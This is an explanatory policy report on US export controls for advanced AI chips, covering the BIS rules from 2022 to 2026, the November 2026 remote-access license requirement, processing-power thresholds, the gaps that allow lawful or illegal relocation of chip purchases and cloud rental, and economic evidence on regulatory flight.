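# Regulatory Flight in Compute Governance: How AI Chip Controls Shift Supply Chains and Cloud Use Across Borders

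## What regulatory flight is and what AI chip controls regulate

Regulatory flight occurs when a rule causes an activity to move to a less regulated jurisdiction, whether or not the move is legal. In AI policy, the term concerns compute, the processing power used to train and run AI models. Most of that power comes from advanced AI chips, which are data-center processors powerful enough to fall under US export controls, such as Nvidia's H100 and B200. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted who may obtain these chips, mainly to slow the development of powerful AI in China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules, and some of the business they restrict has moved elsewhere.

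Governments turned to chips because the other ingredients of AI are hard to control. Data, algorithms and trained models are files that anyone with a copy can share. Chips are physical objects that sellers can withhold and inspectors can count, and a large training run often needs thousands of them and a great deal of electricity. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) sets out this case at length. One of the research questions listed in an appendix concerns regulatory flight: which compute controls are most likely to lose their effect because the activity moves, and how can governments make such moves less likely?

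They gave two examples. US export controls give China a reason to build an advanced chip supply chain without US inputs, which Washington would have little control over. Customers may also prefer the compute providers least able to monitor them. They also worried that malicious actors could seek out black-market chips in smaller countries because the local rules are weak, so ways of detecting this compute might turn out to be important.

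### Production, chips and customers

These examples involve three different movements. Production moves when companies design or make chips somewhere else. Chips move when the hardware itself crosses borders. Customers move when they rent chips abroad and the hardware stays where it is. Any of these can be a lawful relocation, a crime, or something in between, where someone uses a legal gap to obtain what a government meant to deny by a route its rules do not forbid. The remedies differ because a government can prosecute a smuggler but can close a gap only by changing the rule.

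A Chinese manufacturer that builds chips without any US technology breaks no US law. It is harder to tell whether this is regulatory flight, because the definition requires that the rule caused the move. Sastry and colleagues reported that Chinese advances, such as a fairly sophisticated processor for Huawei's phones, made some observers fear that the controls were speeding up China's independence in chipmaking, while others pointed out that China had pursued it long before October 2022. The controls can also have a gap when a company from a restricted country designs a chip and orders it from a foundry, a factory that makes chips under contract, in a third country. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a November 2026 rule mainly about rented compute, also tightened the conditions for such orders. A designer who lies to the foundry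 about a chip's power, so that it leaves the factory without the license it needs, commits a crime.

A cloud company that would need a license to equip a data center in one country may openly build it in another where it needs none. BIS requires a license whenever the buyer's ultimate parent is headquartered in China, wherever the chips are going, because a Chinese company could otherwise avoid the controls by having chips shipped to a foreign subsidiary. Transferring a controlled chip to a user or country without authorization is a crime called diversion. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server builder Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), the group allegedly replaced equipment that had already left for China with non-working replicas of servers, which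 carried manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers.

A developer can train a model on chips on another continent, paying by the hour, without having any chips shipped. This is often legitimate, and a company under no restriction is free to choose a cloud provider that keeps few records about its users. But Chinese companies could also rent chips abroad that they could not buy. McQue (2026), in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, reported on this loophole and on Megaspeed International, a Singapore data center company suspected of selling such access. Since November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has required a license for advanced chips bound for data centers, in any country, that supply a significant volume of compute to companies headquartered in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the US list of arms-embargoed countries, which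 includes China. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the aim was to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions through data centers in third countries. A provider that knowingly sells such access without the license now breaks the law. The status of older deals is less clear. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes some of what BIS now asserts about them as contestable.

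### From design to data center

Making an advanced AI chip involves companies in several countries. Nvidia and a few competitors, most of them American, design the leading chips. Nvidia owns no chip factories, and TSMC, a foundry in Taiwan, makes most of the leading AI chips. The machines for making chips come mainly from the United States, Japan and the Netherlands. The most advanced production requires extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which use light to print very fine circuit patterns on silicon. Only ASML in the Netherlands supplies them to the world's leading foundries. Once the processor is made, TSMC or a specialist contractor joins it to stacks of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that feeds it data, in a step called packaging. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make most of that memory.

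The AI chip supply chain depends on very few companies. Some steps have only one manufacturer, whereas Sastry and colleagues found between 6 and 59 for each dual-use good on the control list of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a group of exporting states. A government with authority over such a company can set conditions for everyone further down the chain, because those customers have no other supplier. The United States can do this through chip designers, design software and machinery, the Netherlands through ASML, and Taiwan through TSMC.

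After packaging, chips reach customers through many more companies. Avellar and Grunewald explain that some customers buy directly from Nvidia, while others buy from server builders such as Super Micro, Dell, Lenovo, Gigabyte and HPE, which mount the chips in complete machines. Others buy through intermediaries. The few major distributors, notably TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics, rarely sell to end customers. They supply resellers, which are numerous, mostly small and spread around the world. The chain ends at data centers. Sastry and colleagues found that the market for renting computing power outside China was also concentrated in 2024, with Amazon, Microsoft and Google in the lead. A customer refused by all three can still look for a smaller provider.

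Some steps in the supply chain are much harder to move than others. Replacing TSMC and ASML would take a country many years, and Sastry and colleagues called a supply chain free of US involvement incredibly challenging to build, but setting up one more reseller is easy. Chips are also harder to detect at a port than uranium, because instruments can pick up uranium's radiation and chips emit nothing that would help a customs officer. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, similarly criticizes the export controls for assuming that somebody can detect diversion through third countries and check on chips after the sale, while providing no means of doing either. Ansari also expects the advantage at the top of the chain to shrink as the period in which a few companies dominate chipmaking ends.

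### How US law applies to a chip made abroad

Suppose TSMC makes an H100 in Taiwan, a distributor in Singapore buys it, and a reseller there sends it on to Malaysia. Even if the chip never enters the United States, BIS claims authority over each of these transactions through two legal concepts.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.14 Reexport* defines a reexport as the shipment of an item subject to US export rules from one foreign country to another. A handover between two parties in the same foreign country is called an in-country transfer and can also need a license. According to the bureau's *Guidance on reexports, exports from abroad, and transfers (in-country)*, an item of US origin remains subject to the rules no matter how many times someone resells it.

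An H100 from a Taiwanese factory is not of US origin, however, and this is where the foreign direct product rule comes in. The same guidance lists four ways in which an item can fall under US export rules:

- A company produced it in the United States.
- It contains more than a set percentage of controlled US content.
- It is the direct product of certain US technology or software.
- It comes from a plant, or from a major component of a plant, that is itself the direct product of such technology or software.

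The last two together make up the foreign direct product rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* defines a "major component" as equipment essential to production, including testing equipment. A single essential machine derived from listed US technology therefore brings a foundry's advanced AI chips under US law, and the leading foundries all use such machines. An earlier version of the provision for advanced chips covered only certain destinations and buyers. It now applies worldwide, and Morrison Foerster considers BIS's November 2026 decision to keep that scope a major development. Whether a chip subject to the rules needs a license depends on the type of chip, where it is going, who will have it and what it will be used for.

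The foreign direct product rule makes the first of the 2024 examples much harder to achieve than it sounds. To escape US jurisdiction, a supply chain would have to avoid not only American chips but also American design software and any essential machine that derives from the listed US technology.

Nvidia and server builders are liable for what happens after a resale only if they have "knowledge" that the reseller intends to divert the chips, as Avellar and Grunewald explain. They may not deliberately ignore signs of diversion, and they must ask questions when a transaction raises red flags. The foreign reseller is also liable, on the principle that "the law follows the goods". BIS can fine a foreign company on its own authority, but a criminal case requires a US Justice Department indictment and then extradition. Investigators would also need the company's records and perhaps a visit to its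 premises, both of which may be impractical without an agreement with the local government.

### Measuring the power of a chip

BIS decides which chips to control largely by their total processing performance (TPP). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gives the formula:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

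MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions per second. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a third, and these steps make up most of a neural network's computation. The factor of 2 is there because data sheets list each step as two operations. The bit length is the size, in bits, of the numbers the chip multiplies.

The H100's data sheet lists about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which already includes the doubling. Multiplying by 8 gives 15,832, or about 15,800. The chip is half as fast with 16-bit numbers, at about 990 trillion operations per second, so multiplying by 16 gives nearly the same result. When the formats give different results, BIS uses the highest. It ignores the larger figures that manufacturers advertise for "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips some of the zeros.

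The H100's TPP is more than three times the main threshold of 4,800. A limit on TPP alone would be easy to get around, since a manufacturer could sell three chips of 1,600 instead of one of 4,800. The rules therefore also consider performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the relevant silicon in square millimeters. A data-center chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 falls into the strictest category if its density is 5.92 or more. For a chip of exactly 1,600, that means silicon no larger than about 270 square millimeters. Somewhat less dense chips face a lighter version of the control. These density rules don't apply to processors for other markets, such as gaming cards, as long as their TPP is below 4,800. Sastry and colleagues listed non-controlled chips, smuggling and cloud access among the ways around the controls. They saw no fundamental obstacle to training a model on many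 linked gaming cards, though with some loss of performance.

A foundry may have only the customer's word for how fast a finished chip will run. BIS therefore makes foundries and packaging contractors presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled data-center chip. Under the 2025 text, they could rebut that presumption with a data sheet from a designer whom BIS had approved or authorized. Alternatively, the foundry or an approved packaging contractor could attest that the finished chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors (an H100 has 80 billion). The text set higher limits in later years for chips without high-bandwidth memory.

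TPP is also the unit for rented compute. According to Morrison Foerster, the new license requirement applies once a data center or a group of linked data centers provides more than 12,000,000 TPP in total to companies from the restricted countries. That is about 760 H100s. Ansari points out that a customer turned away by one provider can split its computing among several providers or jurisdictions. A limit per site or linked group leaves some room for this, since 700 H100s at each of two unconnected data centers would appear to stay below the threshold at both.

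## Legal texts: what US chip rules have covered and left open

Since 2022, the rules have required licenses for different combinations of chip, destination, owner and use, and each combination has left some transactions that needed no license. These gaps show where business could move without breaking the law, but they don't prove that anyone used them. BIS's later amendments to close gaps are some evidence of which ones it came to consider serious.

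### From destination to headquarters

The rule of October 7, 2022 restricted exports mainly by type of chip and by destination, which was China. The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg summarized it as restrictions on advanced chips, transactions for supercomputers, and some dealings with companies on the Entity List, the US register of foreign parties that need a license to receive certain goods. BIS also warned that it might tighten restrictions on companies whose governments prevented American officials from checking how the companies used the goods.

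The rule left three lawful ways around it. BIS controlled a chip only if it combined high processing power with very fast links to other chips, so Nvidia designed the A800 and H800, with slower links, for China. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore could buy an ordinary H100 if the chip would stay there. And a company in China could rent H100s in another country over the internet.

BIS (2023) closed the first two with a rule that took effect on November 17, 2023. The rule dropped the link-speed test and based the control on TPP and performance density. It also extended the license requirement beyond China to three groups of countries, exempting some close partners. Washington considers these groups risky because of national security, missile proliferation or an arms embargo. BIS would normally refuse exports to Macau and to countries in Group D:5, the arms-embargo group, and normally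 approve exports to the rest of the countries it had added.

The bigger change was the headquarters test, which required a license for any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau, even if the company itself was in Singapore or Frankfurt.

Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil were still in none of the three groups, so a company there with no Chinese parent could buy any number of H100s without a license. It could then lawfully rent them to Chinese customers. Shipping them on to China was a crime, but BIS would have had no license application from which to spot the risk beforehand.

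BIS received 43 comments on the 2022 chip controls, and two of its replies concern regulatory flight. A member of Congress passed on a constituent's prediction that foreign products, including Chinese ones, would replace the American goods that the rule kept out of the market. BIS answered that it shared the concern about controls that put only American products at a disadvantage. When other commenters asked for more time to prepare, BIS replied that a six-month delay in 2022 would have let Chinese buyers acquire key chipmaking machines and stockpile parts for supercomputers. A long notice period therefore creates a gap, because buyers can stock up before the rule takes effect.

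### Why renting a chip was not an export

The 2023 rule did not restrict rented compute. Wiley Rein (2026), in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, traces this to a January 2009 advisory opinion in which BIS concluded that providing computing capacity through a grid or cloud service was not subject to US export rules. BIS reaffirmed the position in 2014.

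An export requires a machine, a piece of software or technical knowledge to leave the country or change hands. A cloud customer sends data and instructions to a distant computer and gets results back, but the computer stays where it is. Likewise, BIS did not treat foreigners' remote use of software on American servers as an export, provided they could not download it and received no code, license key or controlled technology.

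In 2009 this was a sensible way to keep ordinary web services out of the licensing system. After 2022 it also let Chinese companies keep renting computing power, a use that people writing about grid computing probably didn't foresee.

It was also unclear whether BIS could change this on its own. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group, argued in June that the bureau had no authority to require a license for remote access. It supported a bill to add such access to the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the law on which BIS bases its chip rules. Since that law gives BIS power over the export, reexport and in-country transfer of items, the argument was stronger against requiring a license for the rental itself than against requiring one for the chips a provider needs to offer it.

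### A worldwide rule that BIS never enforced

BIS tried a different approach in late 2024, when its *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) made data centers in specified countries eligible for advance approval, so that exporters could ship them chips and other controlled equipment quickly. Approval depended on the facility, which is useful because the same country can have both careful operators and front companies. Two months later, *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) tightened controls further up the supply chain, on chipmaking equipment and high-bandwidth memory.

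BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, known as the AI Diffusion Rule, followed in January 2025. It required a license to export advanced chips to any country, with exceptions for destinations and buyers BIS trusted. Close allies faced few limits, while most other countries faced caps on the total computing power they could import. The rule also imposed the first export controls on the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of some advanced closed models.

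A worldwide license requirement is the most direct legal answer to regulatory flight between countries. If chip exports to Malaysia need a license and exports to Thailand don't, a buyer has a reason to set up in Thailand. Requiring a license for both removes that reason. But the rule also burdens every honest buyer, and it gives governments that resent their place in the ranking a motive to look for non-American suppliers.

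The rule was never tested in practice. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg noted that exporters did not have to comply with most of it until May 15, 2025. That same month, after protests from industry and US partners, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. According to Morrison Foerster, it was then unclear which parts of the rule remained valid. The headquarters test was among the parts in doubt.

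### Direct sales to China and purchases by subsidiaries

In January 2026 the administration relaxed the controls on sales to China itself. BIS had normally refused applications to sell advanced chips there, but its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200, which has the same processor as the H100 and more memory, qualifies easily with a TPP of about 15,800. AMD's MI325X only just qualifies, at about 20,900, and Nvidia's B200 does not, at about 36,000.

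An exporter has to meet a list of conditions:

- Shipments of the product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the company has shipped to customers for use in the United States.
- The exports may not delay American orders or divert foundry capacity from American customers.
- An independent laboratory headquartered in the United States must test the chips there before they leave.
- The buyer must screen its own users, so that no unauthorized party gains remote access.
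- The applicant must list the remote users from eight places, including China, Russia and Iran.

The last two conditions show that BIS was already using licenses to regulate remote access ten months before it wrote a general rule about it. But these conditions applied only to buyers who needed a license. A provider in Malaysia with no Chinese parent did not need one, so it did not have to agree to any conditions.

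The policy covers only exports directly from the United States. BIS kept its presumption of denial for chips arriving from third countries and for foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. A Chinese company therefore had a better chance of getting an H200 into Shenzhen than into its own data center in Malaysia. The change removed some of the incentive to buy chips of this class abroad. For a company that wanted B200s, renting them in a third country remained the practical lawful option.

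Some Chinese companies may still have been buying the most powerful chips abroad. The AI Diffusion Rule had moved the headquarters test for these chips from an existing regulation into the new worldwide requirement. When BIS said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the worldwide requirement, an exporter could conclude that the headquarters test no longer applied either. Quartz (2026), drawing on Reuters, reported on the question of whether Chinese AI companies operating in countries like Malaysia had used this opening to obtain Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200, through their subsidiaries.

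BIS rejected that reading on May 31, 2026, in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). It argued that the headquarters test had applied throughout, because the test was older than the AI Diffusion Rule and the promise of non-enforcement covered only what that rule had added. The January 2026 policy supports this position. It kept a presumption of denial for applications on behalf of Chinese-owned subsidiaries abroad, which would make little sense if no one had to apply. Still, exporters had to interpret the rules themselves for a year, and those that wanted to sell had a strong incentive to conclude that the test did not apply.

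The guidance did little about chips that had already arrived. "Bona fide operators" of data centers could keep using, storing and servicing them until further notice, if they were otherwise following the rules. Hogan Lovells, a law firm, takes this to include data centers that may have received chips without a valid license. Another firm, Holland & Knight (2026), notes that BIS did not define the term. If subsidiaries did buy Blackwell chips during that year, many of those chips could stay in service.

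### The suspended rule on affiliates

A company on the Entity List can set up or buy another company whose name is not on the list, and an exporter who checks only names will miss the connection. In September 2025 BIS addressed this with a separate rule, the Affiliates Rule. BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) explains that any company at least 50 percent owned by listed companies, directly or indirectly, would automatically face the same restrictions as its owners. Stakes held by several listed companies are added together.

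The rule was in force for about six weeks before BIS suspended it on November 10, 2025, as part of a trade truce. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs reports that China agreed in exchange to suspend the worldwide application of export controls on rare earths that it had announced that October. Under the suspension's terms, the rule would have come back automatically on November 10, 2026.

It remains suspended. One day before that date, BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension until January 10, 2027.

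Suspending the Affiliates Rule leaves a smaller gap for advanced AI chips than for goods that need a license only because the buyer is on the list. For these chips, the headquarters test already covers any subsidiary with a Chinese ultimate parent, listed or not, but it can miss other companies. A joint venture based in Singapore, half owned by a listed Chinese company and half by local investors, may have no ultimate parent in China. The Affiliates Rule would restrict it automatically. While the rule is suspended, an exporter has to judge whether the venture is really acting for someone else.

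### A license for rented compute

The interim final rule of November 19, 2026 took effect the day it was published, and the public can comment on it until January 19, 2027. Under the rule, renting out a chip is still not an export in itself, and Wiley Rein concludes that the rule narrows the old exemption for cloud services without entirely overturning it. Its effect is still close to treating remote access as an export, which is how news accounts such as AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of an industry newsletter, describe it.

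The license requirement still applies to the movement of the chip, if whoever moves it has "knowledge" that the data center will provide more than 12,000,000 TPP to companies that the headquarters test covers. The Bureau of Industry and Security counts indirect as well as direct access, so a Chinese customer can't avoid the rule by renting through a Singaporean company that rents from a data center in Japan. Exporters, foundries and data centers must also investigate their customers' ownership.

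The rule also covers later changes of use. Suppose a data center in Norway buys 2,000 H100s to serve Norwegian companies and two years later rents half of them to a Chinese AI developer. No chip has moved, but US export rules can treat a change of use within a country as a transfer. The operator therefore needs a license before the new customer starts. Morrison Foerster notes that this applies even if the operator had no part in the original export.

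Building the chips into foreign equipment does not avoid the controls either. Morrison Foerster explains that the usual allowance for products with little controlled American content does not apply if anyone in the supply chain knows the product is going to a data center of the restricted kind.

BIS will review license applications for renting out chips case by case, which is less strict than its rule for buying them. A Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary faces a presumption of denial if it applies to buy 1,000 B200s, but a Malaysian provider that applies to rent the same chips to that company does not. Chinese companies therefore still have some incentive to rent abroad, depending on how readily BIS grants licenses.

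The rule's structure leaves two further gaps, the first of which is inside the United States. The rule covers exports, reexports and in-country transfers, all of which involve a foreign country, so an American data center that bought its chips domestically and rents them to a Chinese company appears to need no license under it. US officials may not mind, since they can demand records from an American provider far more easily than from a foreign one. But if that reading is right, the rule gives Chinese customers a reason to move their rented computing to the United States.

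The second is the exemption for "commercial recommender systems", the software that picks which products or videos to show a user. BIS reasons that these systems, used by online shops and social media companies, do not pose the same threat to national security, which may well be true. But an H100 can also train large language models, and companies like ByteDance and Alibaba do that as well as run very large recommender systems. The exemption depends on what the customer runs from day to day, which the exporter cannot see and the data center may not look at.

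### Counting to 12,000,000

The threshold of about 760 H100s allows, to be exact, 757. These chips usually come in servers of eight, which means 94 full servers.

Nvidia lists the B200 at about 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations per second, excluding sparse calculations. Multiplying by the bit length, 8, gives a TPP of 36,000. The 4-bit rate is twice as high, so multiplying it by 4 gives the same TPP.

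12,000,000 ÷ 36,000 ≈ 333

That is 41 full servers. Because the limit is set in TPP, the permitted number of chips falls as chips become more powerful, and BIS doesn't have to rewrite the rule for each generation.

Morrison Foerster describes "linked data centers", whose compute counts together, as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Unlinked sites count separately. A Chinese customer that rents 757 H100s from a provider in Norway and another 757 from an unrelated provider in Chile therefore has almost 24,000,000 TPP without any license. Each additional unlinked site of that size would add nearly 12,000,000.

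Whether this is a serious weakness depends on what the customer wants to do. Training one model across both sites requires constant data exchange, which is slow over long distances. If the customer connects the sites with its own software, they might count as linked, but each provider would see only a rental below the limit and might have no "knowledge" of the other. Running a finished model for users is much easier to divide, since each site can answer different requests without communicating with the other. A limit per customer would close this gap, but somebody would have to add up rentals across competing providers in many countries, and the rule creates no register for doing so.

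It is also unclear whether compute rented by unrelated customers at one data center counts separately or together. If ten unrelated Chinese companies each rent 100 H100s there, the total is about 15,800,000 TPP. The rule's summary refers to compute supplied to "companies", which suggests adding them up, while the more detailed explanation refers to access for "an entity". Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider keeping the compute for D:5 and Macau customers separate from everyone else's, and lists the threshold and the method of adding up among the key issues for public comments.

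Finally, the rule limits computing power at any one time, not total computation. A customer that rents 757 H100s for a year gets about 6.6 million chip-hours without triggering the rule. One that rents ten times as many for five weeks gets roughly the same amount but is far over the limit. The threshold therefore slows patient developers more than it stops them. Delay matters much less to a developer content to stay some distance behind than to companies at the frontier, which compete to finish first and use many thousands of chips at once.

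### Data centers that were already serving Chinese customers

Data centers that were above the threshold before November 19 have 90 days to get a license if they want to continue. AIAIAI.FYI puts the deadline at February 17, 2027, and reports that shipments in transit when the rule was issued must arrive by December 21, 2026. It also reports that Nvidia told its partners to halt AI server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries.

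Under the rule, an operator that misses the February deadline will "face future export restrictions". This is a serious threat to a cloud company, which needs new chips every few years to stay competitive, but a weaker one to a company that set up one data center for one Chinese customer and never planned to buy more chips.

What the law was before is more contentious, and Morrison Foerster finds BIS's assertions about it contestable. If earlier data centers that gave Chinese companies remote access broke the rules at the time, the companies that supplied or ran them could face penalties for what they did in 2024 or 2025. Otherwise, those companies only have to comply from now on.

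Wiley Rein makes the case for the owners, stating that before November 2026, US export controls did not bar data centers from providing remote access to places where the chips could not be sent. The advisory opinions of 2009 and 2014 support this, and so does the rule itself. BIS calls the control new and gives existing providers 90 days to apply for a license, which suggests that the rule changed the law rather than restated an old prohibition.

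BIS has a better argument where the rental was a sham. The 2023 headquarters test already required a license if a Chinese company owned the chips in practice and the local provider was the buyer only on paper. A license was also required if the exporter knew that the provider would later send the chips to China. The facts of each deployment will therefore probably matter more than the general question, and those facts are in contracts and ownership records that BIS may have trouble getting from abroad.

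### Five countries and an exclusion for American companies

The November 2026 rule finally removed the AI Diffusion Rule from the regulations. BIS restored the earlier list of countries that need a license for advanced chips and added five: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The license requirement applies regardless of who the data center's customers are. A Malaysian bank that wants 16 H100s for its own use now needs a license.

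BIS gives one reason for choosing these five countries, a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The argument for a country list is that it puts the licensing burden where diversion is a problem. BIS learns who the buyer is from a license application before the chip leaves, and it lacked this information for Malaysia and Singapore for four years. The argument against a list is that a smuggler who used a front company in Malaysia can register the next one in an unlisted country, while an honest Malaysian bank can't move. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser, which shortens the delay in responding to such moves but doesn't remove it.

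A provider that moves from Thailand to an unlisted country escapes the rule's country license, but it still needs a license to serve Chinese customers above the threshold, because that requirement applies in every foreign country. Moving the data center therefore achieves little for rented compute. It may still help chip smugglers considerably, since a smuggler who hides the real destination would never apply for the second license.

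The five-country requirement does not apply to companies headquartered in the United States or with an ultimate parent there. For example, Microsoft can equip a data center in Malaysia without a license, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply for one and wait. The exclusion comes with reporting duties, which *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes as monthly reports. Morrison Foerster specifies that these duties fall on whoever exports or transfers the chips.

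This will probably shift some business in the five countries toward American cloud providers, which Washington can supervise more easily. It also makes an American headquarters valuable to smugglers. A front company registered in Delaware would have to lie about being the real user, which is a crime, but BIS would learn of the shipment from a report, so it would have no application to refuse.

The rule's authorship was also unusual. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written it. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". The text leaves wide discretion over licensing decisions, which will determine how much of the old trade continues.

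### Chip designers and countries that tolerate evasion

BIS also tightened the presumption, in force since January 2025, that the chips foundries and packaging contractors handle are controlled data-center chips. The law firm ArentFox Schiff explains that the presumption covers logic chips made with 16/14-nanometer or finer processes, or with non-planar transistors, and that there were three ways to overcome it.

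The November rule removes some of these for designers that are not approved or authorized and are located, or have their ultimate parent, in a place where AI chip exports require a license. Since Malaysia, Singapore and the other three are now such places, the change reaches well beyond Chinese companies. A Chinese designer gains nothing by opening an office in Singapore to order chips from a Taiwanese foundry, but a genuine Singaporean start-up designing chips for cars may also have more to prove.

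Such a company can apply to become an approved designer. In April 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) moved the application deadline to December 31, 2026. After that date, applicants may count as authorized designers for 180 days. BIS presents the tightening as a way to oversee companies from certain countries that use advanced factories in third countries.

Under the last part of the rule, Commerce will watch for countries whose governments tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions, new license requirements for chips, or a lower status in the US export control system. It may also put the companies and people involved on the Entity List or temporarily ban exports to them.

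The 2022 rule threatened companies whose governments blocked inspections. The new rule threatens the country's wider trade with the United States, so a government that profits from lax enforcement has more to lose. Import restrictions would hurt Malaysia or Thailand immediately. The threat is less convincing for a small country that sells little to the United States and buys few chips openly, and a hidden data center would also be hardest to find in such a country.

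## Theory and precedent: when controls drive activity abroad

A gap in the chip rules matters only if someone gains by using it. Moving a business abroad costs money, the new location may be worse than the old one, and an illegal move can end in a fine or a prison sentence. A simple inequality puts these considerations together. An actor moves when

B > M + Q + p × F

B is the benefit of escaping the rule and M is the cost of moving. Q is the loss of quality, such as slower chips or less reliable electricity. The last term is the expected penalty, which is the probability of detection, p, times the penalty, F.

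In a hypothetical case, a company would gain $3.0 million by obtaining chips through a front company abroad. Setting up the front costs $1.0 million, and delays and poor technical support cost another $0.5 million. If the authorities catch the company, it pays a $20 million penalty. At a 5 percent chance of detection, the expected penalty is $1.0 million and the total cost is $2.5 million, so the company sets up the front. At 10 percent, the expected penalty is $2.0 million and the total cost is $3.5 million, so it does not. The company breaks even at 7.5 percent.

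A government that can't raise the chance of detection could raise the penalty instead. At a 5 percent chance, a fine of more than $30 million would keep this company at home. But a fine only deters someone who can pay it. If the front company has $2 million in assets and prosecutors can't reach the people behind it, the effective penalty is $2 million. Even at a 10 percent chance of detection, that adds only $0.2 million to the expected cost, and moving is still clearly profitable. Late detection also weakens the deterrent. In the recent smuggling cases that *5G CATS* (2026) describes, investigators reconstructed the route from shipping and payment records months or years afterward, when the buyer may already have gotten much of the intended use out of the chips.

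If the move is legal, the last term is zero. The company in the example would then face costs of $1.5 million and a benefit of $3.0 million, and only a change in the rule could stop it from moving.

The benefit of leaving also varies widely between actors. A company that has to file a report saves the cost of the report by leaving, while one that cannot get chips at all may gain the value of its whole project. Most research on relocation concerns the first kind of company, which limits what we can learn from it about Chinese developers.

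### How often companies relocate

A business engages in regulatory arbitrage when it arranges its affairs to fall under the most convenient rules. This is easiest when little has to move physically. In the 1960s, for example, US law capped the interest that American banks could pay on deposits, and many depositors moved their dollars to London, where the cap did not apply.

The largest body of evidence is about factories, which are harder to move than bank deposits. According to the pollution haven hypothesis, strict environmental rules drive polluting industries to countries with lax ones. For a long time, researchers found little evidence of this. Karlsson (2025), in *Do stringent environmental regulations really hurt competitiveness?*, quotes a major review from 2014 that called the effect on trade and investment "negligible compared to other factors". Newer studies have found larger effects.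 Karlsson re-examined them with a more rigorous model of trade between 31 countries from 1990 to 2006, and found that strict policy reduced exports of polluting goods, but only in some manufacturing sectors.

Studies of investment have also found modest effects. Hanna (2010), in *US Environmental Regulation and FDI*, followed American multinationals from 1966 to 1999 and estimated that, because of amendments to the Clean Air Act, regulated firms held 5.3 percent more assets abroad and produced 9 percent more there. The heavily regulated firms did not turn disproportionately to developing countries, where one might expect the rules to be weakest. Keller and Levinson studied foreign investment in US states between 1977 and 1994 and found small deterrent effects in the most polluting industries, but no large or widespread effects.

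The OECD's *Foreign direct investment and energy prices* covers 3,364 listed manufacturers from 24 countries, all of which already owned assets abroad. Among companies whose energy prices at home were rising, a 1 percent rise relative to prices in China was associated with about 0.7 percent more foreign assets. By the same estimates, a carbon tax of $55 per tonne in developed countries alone would raise the foreign share of these companies' assets by 2.6 percentage points, from an average of 27 percent. Falling energy prices had no statistically significant effect in the other direction. If chip buyers behave the same way, relaxing a control may not bring back the customers it drove away.

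One common explanation for the small effects is that pollution control is a small part of most companies' costs. Levinson and Taylor doubt that this is enough in *Unmasking the pollution haven effect*, because a small cost should still have some effect, and some studies have found larger effects in cleaner industries.

Mobility probably explains more. Ederington, Levinson and Minier (2003), in *Footloose and Pollution-Free*, found that the industries with the highest pollution-control costs were the least able to move. Among polluting industries that could move easily, those costs had a significant effect on trade. The AI supply chain is similar, since some of the strictest controls apply to foundries and makers of lithography machines, the companies least able to move.

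Smarzynska and Wei (2001), in *Pollution Havens and Foreign Direct Investment*, suggested that countries with weak environmental rules often also have corrupt officials, and that corruption deters investors. A cloud company might avoid a corrupt country because it would have to keep hardware worth hundreds of millions of dollars there. But corruption helps a smuggler who needs a customs officer to ignore a shipment of servers.

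Kässi and Lehdonvirta (2026), in *The Impact of Data Transfer Restrictions on Data Centre Geography*, studied how laws that make it harder to send personal data abroad affect where data centers open. Companies can comply with such laws by processing the data at home, so these laws pull computing into the country that passes them. On average, more data centers opened after a country tightened its law, but the estimate was imprecise. The increase was statistically significant in larger economies and bigger where electricity was cheap. They found no sign of effects on other countries in the same region. Their data mainly cover large commercial facilities and may miss small operators, including those that would suit customers who want to conceal their activity.

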